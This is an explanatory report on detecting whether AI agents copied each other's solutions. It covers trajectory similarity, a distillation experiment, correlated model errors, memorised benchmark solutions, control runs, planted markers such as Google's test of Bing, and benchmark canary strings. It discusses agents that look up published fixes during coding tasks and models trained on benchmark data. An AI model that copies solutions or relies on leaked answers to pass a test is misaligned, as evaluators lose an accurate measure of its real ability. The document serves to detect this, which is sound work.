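| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
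| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 77.5% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 2.87 |

They report that models from the same family score 5.9 percentage points higher in Action Graph Similarity than models from different families, but this figure comes from only three pairs on 50 tasks. The two same-family pairs scored 87.2% (Anthropic) and 86.7% (DeepSeek), and the cross-family pair scored 81.1%. The Anthropic pair, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 83.0% in the main results, so one pair's score can change by four points between analyses. The main results point the same way but for only one family, with averages of about 84% for the two Anthropic models and 77% for the other 16.

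The most striking result is that Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was closer to Claude in its thinking mode than any other model from outside Anthropic on both measures. It also scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.1 on optional tools and on the use of earlier outputs, though not on the overall average. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Claude and Kimi-K2 both began by looking up the customer by email address, while GPT-5 skipped this and searched by name and postcode.

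Kimi-K2's lead over Opus is too small to mean much. It leads by 1.6 points on optional tools and 1 point on the use of earlier outputs, while changing its temperature alone moved its overall score by about 5 points. Its general similarity to Claude is better supported, since it scored well above DeepSeek V3-0324 at every temperature tested. But the standard version of Kimi-K2 scored only 77.9%, near the average for models from other companies. Some of the thinking version's similarity may therefore come from the reference model also being in thinking mode. DeepSeek V3.1 also scored higher with thinking than without, though by a smaller margin.

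Yang and colleagues also checked whether Kimi-K2 resembles all capable models equally. On 50 tasks, its similarity was 81.9% to Claude and 76.1% to GPT-5, which they take as a sign that it inherited its behaviour from Claude. However, all eight models in this test were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1's gap of 7.7 points was larger than Kimi-K2's 5.8. GPT-5 may just work in an unusual way. The result shows that models aren't all equally alike, but it doesn't show that Kimi-K2 in particular learned from Claude.

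### The distillation experiment

Companies rarely disclose whether they trained on a competitor's outputs, so Yang and colleagues created a case in which they knew the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs from the airline and shop tasks. They then measured whether its behaviour had become more like Claude's, and whether it had become more like that of DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training.

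Action Graph Similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while similarity to R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. For comparison, they also used graph edit distance, an older method that counts the changes needed to turn one whole graph into another. By that method, the model became much more similar to both:

| Measure | Change towards Claude | Change towards R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | +0.05 | −0.17 |
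| Habits between calls | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Use of earlier outputs | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Action Graph Similarity | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Graph edit distance, as a similarity | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Response Pattern Similarity (1 to 5) | +1.36 | +0.81 |

The student probably became more similar to both models because training made it better at the tasks, and competent agents resemble one another. Its Response Pattern Similarity to both models also rose, which Yang and colleagues attribute to more fluent writing in general. An investigator who measured similarity only to the suspected teacher could easily mistake this kind of improvement for distillation. Comparing the student with an unrelated model as well helps avoid this mistake.

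The parts of Action Graph Similarity did not contribute equally. The student's similarity to Claude in its choice of optional tools rose by only 0.05, and the contrast on that part comes mostly from the student becoming less similar to R1. Similarity to Claude rose most in the use of earlier outputs, but similarity to R1 rose there too, as expected, since most competent agents score highly on that measure.

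This is the best evidence that the method can detect one model's influence on another, but it comes from one student, one teacher and one control. The training runs also came from the same benchmark as the test, so the student may have learned what Claude does on these tasks rather than its general habits. If a company distilled Claude on other kinds of work, the resulting model might show much weaker signs of Claude's influence.

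### Other causes of similar trajectories

Evidence from a coding model also suggests that students adopt their teachers' way of working. Oderinwale compared how often agents used various short sequences of actions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(average of the two distributions) − average of H(first) and H(second)

Here H is entropy, a measure in bits of how varied a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if two agents use each action in the same proportion and 1 if they have no actions in common. Suppose A spends half its steps reading and half editing, while B spends half reading and half testing. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average is half reading, a quarter editing and a quarter testing, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

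The divergence between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a model trained on its runs was 0.25, compared with 0.518 between different generations of the same model family. But the divergence between runs of the same model in two different scaffolds was 0.533, so changing the scaffold altered an agent's behaviour about as much as changing the model's generation.

A shared scaffold can also make different models behave alike. In a preliminary test on 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools in a simple scaffold and 76% in OpenHands, which explicitly advises agents to do things like combine several actions. If A and B both run in OpenHands, their similar choices may come from its instructions.

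Models can acquire the same habits in several ways besides distillation. Developers may train them on the same public examples of tool use, or reward the same polite and cautious style of customer service. Oderinwale also found that models from similar release periods behave alike. A high score is consistent with all of these explanations, as is agreement between two models' answers. None of them involves copying at run time, and in both studies the agents worked separately, so the similarities arose without any agent reading another's run.

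As with code, trajectory similarity supports a claim of run-time copying only if B's run is closer to A's than isolated runs of B's model with B's scaffold are. Habits that B shows on every task aren't evidence that it copied on a particular one, so the informative steps are those unusual for B.

### Copying a solution and following a transcript

What B copied should also affect how closely its trajectory resembles A's. If B copies A's finished solution, B can skip the work that produced it, so its trajectory should differ from A's. If A published its whole transcript and B follows it, the two trajectories should be similar. This is an inference from how an agent could use each kind of material, not a measured result.

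Suppose A needed two attempts to fix the username check:

| Run | Steps | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A, the original | search, open, test, open, edit, test, edit, test | 1.00 |
| B copies A's solution | search, open, edit, test | 0.50 |
| B follows A's transcript but skips the failed attempt | search, open, test, open, edit, test | 0.75 |

However, a low score would not show that B copied the solution. An agent that spotted the fault immediately would also search, open, edit and test, and would get the same 0.50. The difference would be in the arguments of those actions, because the independent agent would open the project's validator and the copying agent would open A's page. That difference has to be found in the search logs rather than the similarity score. A high score is more useful, as long as independent runs rarely reach it.

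Developers already rely on agents to follow earlier runs. *ExpeL* (2023) describes an agent that retrieves successful trajectories from similar tasks and uses them as examples, partly because an agent repeating a task then only has to imitate the earlier trajectory closely. This reasoning explains the design but doesn't show how closely agents actually imitate.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that store past tasks with their outputs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation alone is weak evidence of imitation, because similar tasks tend to have similar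 solutions anyway.

Xiong and colleagues' comparison of different memories is more convincing. All versions of an agent started with the same stored examples. The medical-records agent answered 38.9% of the questions correctly when it added only correct outputs to its memory, but only 13.0% when it added every output, including its mistakes. With no additions, it answered 16.9% correctly. The driving agent's success rate was 50.9% when it added only correct outputs and 32.5% when it added everything. The memory's contents clearly influenced the agents, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that agents tend to repeat errors from the examples they retrieve.

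This is evidence that agents follow earlier work, but only indirect evidence for the inference about transcripts. The stored examples were mainly outputs, such as code or a planned route, rather than full records of an agent's steps. The distillation experiment used full runs, and the student became more like its teacher, but the student learned from those runs in training rather than reading them during a task.

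There is less evidence for the other half of the inference, that copying a solution makes a trajectory less like the author's. In the Django transcript described earlier, the 68 messages before the agent opened the official fix are still part of the trajectory, so the run as a whole could resemble an independent attempt. An investigator should therefore compare the steps before and after the look-up separately. Some agents will test a copied fix thoroughly or work out why it is correct, which would make even the later steps look like independent work.

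An experiment could test both halves of the inference directly. Researchers could run the same agent many times on one task under three conditions: with no outside help, with A's finished solution, and with A's full transcript. If the inference is right, runs with the transcript should resemble A's run most, and runs with only the solution should resemble it least. To distinguish imitation from ordinary problem-solving, the researchers could add a pointless step to some copies of the transcript, such as opening an unrelated file. If the agent opens that file only after reading an altered copy, it is following the transcript, because the task gives it no reason to open the file.

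## Models that share training data

Tests for copying usually treat honest solvers as independent once the task is fixed. If agents A and B have never seen each other's work, then A's choice of a variable name should give no information about B's. For two unrelated students, this is roughly true. For two language models it usually isn't, because both learned to program from much the same public code, documentation and forum posts. This leads to an argument against using human programmers as a baseline:

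1. A match is evidence of copying only if honest solvers rarely produce it.
2. Models that learned from overlapping text make the same choices more often than unrelated people do.
3. A baseline from unrelated people therefore underestimates how often honest models match, and so overstates the evidence for copying.

Using human programmers to estimate how often models would independently make the same choice can greatly overstate the evidence of copying. Suppose A's program contains an oddly named helper function, and one human programmer in 1,000 would choose that name. If copiers keep the name 90% of the time, finding it in B's program raises a 10% prior probability of copying to 99%. But suppose 20% of comparable models use the name without copying. Of 1,000 pairs of agents, 100 copied and 900 independent, 90 copied pairs and 180 independent pairs will match. Copying accounts for 90 of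 the 270 matches, so the probability rises to only 33%. It would reach 95% only if the name appeared in no more than about one independent run in 190.

### Why outputs alone can't settle the question

Comparing more outputs doesn't solve the problem, because a common source can produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as copying. Suppose an investigator has A's and B's solutions to many tasks like the username task, and each task allows two repairs: changing the pattern or adding a line of code. Here are two possible explanations for their agreement:

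- **Copying.** A changes the pattern in 60% of tasks. B copies A in half of the tasks. In the other half it makes its own choice, and changes the pattern 60% of the time.
- **Common source.** In half of the tasks, both models learned the repair from the same tutorial, which changes the pattern 60% of the time. In the other half, each makes its own choice, and changes the pattern 60% of the time.

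Both explanations predict the same results:

| Result | Calculation | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both change the pattern | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Both add a line | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 28% |
| They choose differently | The remainder | 24% |

The same holds for any pattern of agreement. Probability theory allows us to write the joint distribution of two outputs in either of these ways:

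P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b, given a)

P(a, b) = sum over c of P(c) × P(a, given c) × P(b, given c)

The first line describes B responding to A's output, and the second describes both responding to a source c. Since c can be as detailed as necessary, a common source can produce any distribution that copying can, and vice versa. Telling copying from a common source therefore requires evidence besides the outputs, such as dates, logs, or an experiment that changes A's solution. Dates can rule out some sources. If A first published a solution yesterday and B's model finished training last year, B can't have memorised A's text, although older text could still have led both models to the same solution.

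### How often models make the same mistakes

The best evidence that models agree more than independent solvers would comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face covered 349 open models, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models, many of them proprietary. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

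| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than expected | 100% | 97.5% |

Some of the closest pairs have an obvious connection. One of Meta's Llama models that accepts images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But the most similar pair that Kim and colleagues discuss has no publicly stated connection. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, or all but about four. Ordinary overlap in training data is unlikely to explain this, because most other pairs presumably had such overlap too, and the average agreement was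 60%. One model may derive from the other, or both from a third, but we can't tell which from the answers.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the Helm questions they both missed, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so on about 74%. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where having the same architecture added another 8. A baseline built from weaker models is therefore likely to underestimate how often two strong agents agree.

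These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families as judges that choose the better of two responses. On the RewardBench dataset, the errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. The correlation between frontier judges and comparable open-weight judges was only 0.07. If these figures apply to coding, an investigator who used open-weight models as the baseline for two frontier agents would expect too few shared errors and wrongly treat the agents' shared errors as suspicious. The experiment doesn't show what causes the pattern, which was weaker on a second dataset, where Gemini judges shared only slightly more errors than open-weight ones.

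Programs provide more direct evidence. When Ron and colleagues had agents write the missile-interceptor program, using different agent systems did little to make the faults more varied. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) among pairs from different systems. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests failed later.

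### Tempting options and faulty questions

Some of this agreement would occur without shared training data, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline for multiple-choice tests. Suppose people who miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two unconnected people who both miss it will choose the same option with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Much of the 60% average on Helm could come from questions like this.

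*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote therefore did worse than the best single model, getting 84.3% of questions right compared with 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Without human answers to the same questions, it is unclear how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

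A test's format can also make models agree. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. The pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

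*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for models' preferences for certain answer letters by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions that both models missed. This preserves how often each model chooses each letter but breaks any link between the two models' answers to a particular question. GPT-4.1 and Claude still seemed to share some confident errors on a science test, but the sample was only 46 questions, and one comparison with 12 shared errors wasn't statistically significant. On one question where the answer key said B, all four models in the study chose D, so the key may be wrong and the models' shared answer correct.

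### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected overlap of 82%, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that avoids this problem:

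CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Multiplying the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adding the products gives the observed agreement on a question. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four options and the other assigns 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, their agreement is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.46. The observed agreement for a whole test is the average over its questions.

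The expected agreement depends on p₁ and p₂, the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. If every question has k options,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.7 and four options, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

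Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with models from other developers in the same group on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

However, the formula assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two independent models each answer half of the questions correctly and, when wrong, choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. They would score about 0.08 instead of 0. CAPA also needs a fixed list of options, so to apply it to programs, an investigator would have to list the possible choices for each design decision, such as how to reject a username with a line break.

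### Using other models as the baseline

A better way to allow for tempting options is to see how often other models choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok. Each model answered questions from ten benchmarks five times. For every pair of models, the researchers compared each answer from one with each answer from the other. They left out the comparisons in which both answers were right, and calculated how often the rest consisted of two identical wrong answers. The expected value is

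expected agreement = pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates, and the fraction is the probability that both are wrong if at least one is. The last term, h, is how often two wrong answers to the same question agree, estimated from the other 36 models. A wrong answer that most models choose raises h, and therefore the expected agreement.

Suppose one model is wrong 40% of the time, the other is wrong 50% of the time, and h is 0.5. The fraction is 0.2/0.7, and multiplying it by h gives an expected agreement of about 14.3%. If the observed agreement is 30%, the chance-adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143), or about 0.18.

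The actual scores averaged about 0.14 for both the pairs whose ordinary writing was most similar in meaning and the pairs whose writing was least similar. Models therefore shared errors more often than the formula predicted, even after it allowed for tempting options. The formula uses overall error rates, so it underestimates how often two models both fail on questions that are hard for all models, which may explain part of the excess.

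Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models share errors. They used a data-compression program to compare the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they have patterns in common. After they adjusted for how often each character appears, the most similar pairs had an average error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar. Similarities in ordinary writing therefore modestly predict shared mistakes on unrelated tests. If B's own model is unavailable, this comparison could help an investigator choose a substitute.

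The same approach could work for code. For each arbitrary detail in A's solution, the investigator would measure how often models other than A and B produce it. This accounts for habits that most models share, but not for a source that only A and B have in common. If both learned from the same teacher model, B will still match A more often than the other models do, just as it would if it had copied A.

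### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Some researchers have measured shared errors without multiple-choice options, but the results need careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro compares these figures with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

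This conclusion is too strong, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts don't. Suppose half of the outcomes are "yes", and two forecasters independently choose numbers at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures. Comparing forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and "no" would avoid this problem.

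The models may also have known some of the answers, since the questions had been resolved as early as 2019. Spiro treated a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Excluding these questions, 27.1% of the total, raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. But the rule misses any question whose answer only one or two models had learned.

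In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 had fewer than 15 billion. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and averaged each model's errors on each question. Across pairs of models, these averages had a mean correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme values.

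All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which could produce a correlation in the same way as Spiro's outcomes. But the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed this trend, so the models shared other errors. Models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than those from different families. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that shared training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key could all cause such correlations. They found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, too few to explain most of the correlation.

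### Memorised solutions

Shared training text can give two models the same habit, such as a naming convention, or the same complete solution. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced the maintainers' published username patch from memory. A memorised solution explains a long exact match much better than a shared habit does, and it can make B's code identical to A's even if B had no network access.

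*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test for this kind of memory in SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding tasks that includes the username fix. Human experts divide each task description into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. At first, the model sees only the task's identifier and a few pieces. It can't see the project's files, the tests or the reference solution. After each response, the experts check whether it contains details of the task that they haven't revealed. If it does, they can ask for more concrete evidence of recall. Otherwise, they can reveal another piece.

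In the username task, a model given only the identifier and the fact that the problem concerned validation might name the right file or suggest `\Z`. Naming the file would be weak evidence of memorisation, because a model familiar with Django could guess where the username checks are. Reciting the patch's line numbers would be much stronger evidence. Running the same test on similar tasks published after the model's training would show how often it can guess such details without having seen the solution.

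### Searching for an answer or confirming one

Memory can also make a search look like copying. If B already suspects that `\Z` is the answer and opens A's page to confirm it, the transcript shows B reading the solution and then writing it. To investigate how often agents search this way, *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without any tools on questions from four benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models answered 20% to 62% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and 39% on average.

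The researchers then traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared in the transcript. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share exceeded 60% in later rounds. In the username task, a search for `\Z` before any page had mentioned it would suggest that B was checking its own idea, but it wouldn't show whether B had memorised the patch or worked out the fix.

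To measure search without this help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depended on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model tested answered fewer than 2% correctly. With tools, 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The rankings also changed. For example, GLM 5.1 scored 17 points more than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp but 4 points less on the new questions.

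The new questions were probably not much harder, because people solved 31% of them, compared with 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Memory therefore seems to account for much of the BrowseComp scores. Memory may still have helped on the new questions, because they combine recent facts with older ones. For example, one starts with a software vulnerability from 2026 but asks for the year of an earlier vulnerability in a different program, which is 2020.

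### Controls with the same training

An investigator can account for the influence of shared training text without identifying it, by running B's model on the same task many times without access to A's solution and counting how often the suspicious detail appears. This rate includes the effect of everything B's model learned in training. If 200 out of 1,000 isolated runs contain A's odd function name, B would be expected to use that name about 20% of the time without copying.

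This works because separate runs of one model can be independent even when different models are not. In several runs, Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of copies of one model answer each question without communicating. They measured how far each answer deviated from the model's average on that question in that run. Teammates' deviations were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). When deviations were measured from the model's average over all runs instead, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because some runs had used a different prompt. Control runs therefore need the same prompt as B.

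There are four kinds of control, and each removes different explanations for a match:

| Control | Run-time copying of A's solution | Memory of A's solution | Influence of older shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's model without access to A's solution | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Tasks and solutions published after both models were trained | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Runs without any tools | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
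| Runs made before A published | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Running B's model without access to A's solution is the most generally useful control, but the developer may have withdrawn the version B used, and another model from the same company may not be a good substitute. If A's solution was public before B's model was trained, the isolated runs may also reproduce it from memory. Such runs give the right baseline for detecting run-time copying, but they don't show that B could have found the solution independently. If every isolated run reproduces A's code, a match between A and B is no evidence of run-time copying.

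New tasks rule out memory of their solutions only if the training dates are accurate. Developers can update a model after its main training, and *LiveBrowseComp* excluded prominent events because models can learn about them within days. A new task can also have an old solution. If someone introduces the username bug into a new project tomorrow, both agents may write `\Z` because they learned from the same ten-year-old advice about text patterns. New tasks therefore work best when combined with isolated runs of B's model.

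Runs without tools show what a model can produce from memory and reasoning alone. They suit factual questions better than programming, because a coding agent without a command line can't inspect the project or test its repair, and so may fail even if its model knows the solution. For coding tasks, blocking only the network and leaving the local tools in place works better. If B's model produces `\Z` without tools, B didn't need A's page but may still have used it.

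Runs from before A published are the only ones in the table that could not have copied or memorized A's solution, because it didn't exist yet. But the investigator can use only the runs that someone kept, and these often come from an older model. If the older model was less accurate, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would share fewer errors with A than B's model does, so the baseline would be too low. The earlier runs could also have copied the maintainers' patch, if that was public before A published.

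The strongest design combines several controls, such as isolated runs of B's model on a new task that A solved after B's model was trained. If none of 300 such runs produces the odd function name, the true rate of honest matches is probably below 1%. Finding the name in B's program would then raise a 10% prior probability of copying to about 91% or more.

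## Planted markers and decoy solutions

To plant a marker, an investigator adds a detail that other agents are unlikely to produce independently to a solution before publishing it, then looks for that detail in their solutions. This avoids most of the work of measuring how rarely independent agents produce an unusual detail, which can take thousands of isolated runs. The investigator can calculate in advance how often a planted detail would appear in independent solutions, but that rate is unknown for an odd comment that is distinctive only by accident. eWeek quotes Google's Matt Cutts comparing the method to a mapmaker drawing a fake street to see whether other maps copy it.

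### The arithmetic of a marker

Many parts of a program can take either of two forms without any change in what the program does. Two independent checks can come in either order, for example, and a condition can read `a < b` or `b > a`. Suppose the investigator finds k such choices in A's program and flips a coin for each. If an honest agent is equally likely to choose either form, and its choices are independent,

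P(all k choices match by accident) = 1/2ᵏ

If a pattern has 20 independent markers, each with two equally likely values, an agent that didn't copy has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching all of them. If copiers keep the whole pattern half the time, a full match has a likelihood ratio of about 524,000, which would raise a 10% prior probability of copying to more than 99.99%.

The calculation holds only if a model is equally likely to choose either form. Suppose that in each of the 20 places, models choose one form 90% of the time, and the investigator, picking by hand, chooses that form too. An honest agent would then match all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 4, and the same 10% prior rises only to 31%.

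Choosing the marker by coin flips protects against accidental matches on average. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible markers matches B's program, so a marker drawn without reference to that program has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. But the coins may happen to pick mostly common forms, and that marker would be much easier to match by chance. The investigator can reduce this risk by running B's model in isolation beforehand and dropping any choice where the model strongly favors one form. A hundred runs are enough to spot a choice where the model uses the same form 90% of the time.

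A copier may change a few details, so the investigator should decide in advance how many matches count as evidence of copying. An independently written program has a (190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 chance, or about 1 in 5,000, of matching at least 18 of 20 choices.

The username fix is too short to hold 20 choices, but A's page could also include a test. If the test uses a random four-letter username followed by a line break, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible names, so matching the name by chance is almost as unlikely as matching 19 two-way choices. However, B can copy the fix without the test.

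### Google's test of Bing

Google used planted markers in 2010 to find out whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was drawing on its results. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes how the suspicion arose. For the misspelled query "torsoraphy", Google corrected the spelling to "tarsorrhaphy" and put a Wikipedia article on that medical procedure first. Bing put the same article first without correcting the spelling. Then, in October, the two engines' top ten results began to overlap more. These similarities had more than one possible explanation, and Microsoft later attributed the October change to a new ranking algorithm.

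Google's engineers made up about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, Google and Bing returned nothing for them, or at most a few poor matches. Google then wrote code that forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each query. From 17 December, about 20 engineers entered the queries on laptops at home and clicked the top result. They used Internet Explorer with Suggested Sites and the Bing Toolbar switched on, both of which could report a user's browsing to Microsoft. By 31 December, Bing was showing the planted pages for some of the queries. It ultimately did so for seven to nine out of 100, depending on when Google checked.

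Microsoft denied copying. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, senior vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anonymous records of users' clicks were one of more than 1,000 inputs to Bing's rankings, and called Google's test a form of "click fraud". In Search Engine Land's *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*, Bing's head of development, Harry Shum, described the practice as "watching users". Bing said it recorded the searches people made on many websites and the pages they visited next, and that it had no signal specific to Google.

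The two companies disagreed mainly about the word "copy". Bing's results for these queries did depend on Google's under the counterfactual test, because if Google had forced a different page to the top, the engineers would have clicked it and Bing would presumably have shown it. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts draws the similarly limited conclusion that clicks on Google feed into Bing's rankings. He also cites a paper in which Microsoft researchers appear to have extracted spelling corrections from Google's web addresses, as evidence that at least one project targeted Google specifically. The planted queries can't settle whether Bing treated Google differently from other sites. Testing that would have required planting queries on a second search engine too.

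The test also can't show how much Bing relied on Google for ordinary searches. For a made-up query, the engineers' clicks were the only information Bing had, but for a common query it had plenty of other evidence about which page was best. Cutts explains that Google suspected the practice affected many kinds of query and used rare ones because they were easiest to test. Similarly, if an investigator publishes the only solution to an obscure task, agents may rely on it more than they would on one page among hundreds.

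More than 90 of the planted results never appeared on Bing, even though Google's engineers had clicked on them. Bing said the signal was often too weak for its algorithm to use. A missing marker is therefore poor evidence that nothing was copied, though even a few markers that do appear can prove copying.

### Canary strings in benchmark files

Benchmark authors use markers to find out whether a model has trained on their tests. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that each task in BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests for language models, contains a long random identifier, or canary string. According to *BetterBench* (2024), developers can search for such a string and leave any document that contains it out of the training data, and benchmark authors can test whether a finished model can recite it.

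Several models can reproduce a canary string, a long random identifier planted in text. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) names GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can't guess such an identifier, so each model's training data must have included text containing it.

Gemini 3 Pro may have learned the BIG-bench canary string without seeing any of the benchmark's tasks. Other benchmarks include the string, and it also appears in blog posts about evaluation. Google chooses to remove documents that contain benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string, so the model could have learned the string from a discussion of BIG-bench. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4-base saw some of the tasks, because it could recall large parts of the code for four of the 19 tested.

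If a model doesn't reproduce the canary string, that is weak evidence that its training data didn't include the benchmark's tasks. Someone may have reposted the tasks without the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely in the data for the model to memorize it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination in agents' decisions, describes its canary as "a tripwire, not a contamination test" for this reason.

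*AgentFairBench* also shows how easy it is to overestimate a marker's rarity. Its canary is 28 characters long, and a program flags any submission that contains it with up to about four characters changed. The researchers ran the program on 528 pieces of model-written text from prompts that never mentioned the canary, and it flagged none. The highest similarity was 0.308, and the threshold is 0.85. They also calculated that random text would produce the exact canary at a given position with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁴.

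That second figure overstates the canary's rarity because it treats all 28 characters as random, when only the last six are. The other 22 are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that knew the naming convention could write those and invent the last six, each of which is one of 16 digits and letters. It would come within four changes of the canary if it got at least two of the six right, which would happen about one time in 20. The researchers say the measured rate is the one to trust, but their control texts came from prompts that gave the model no reason to write a canary.

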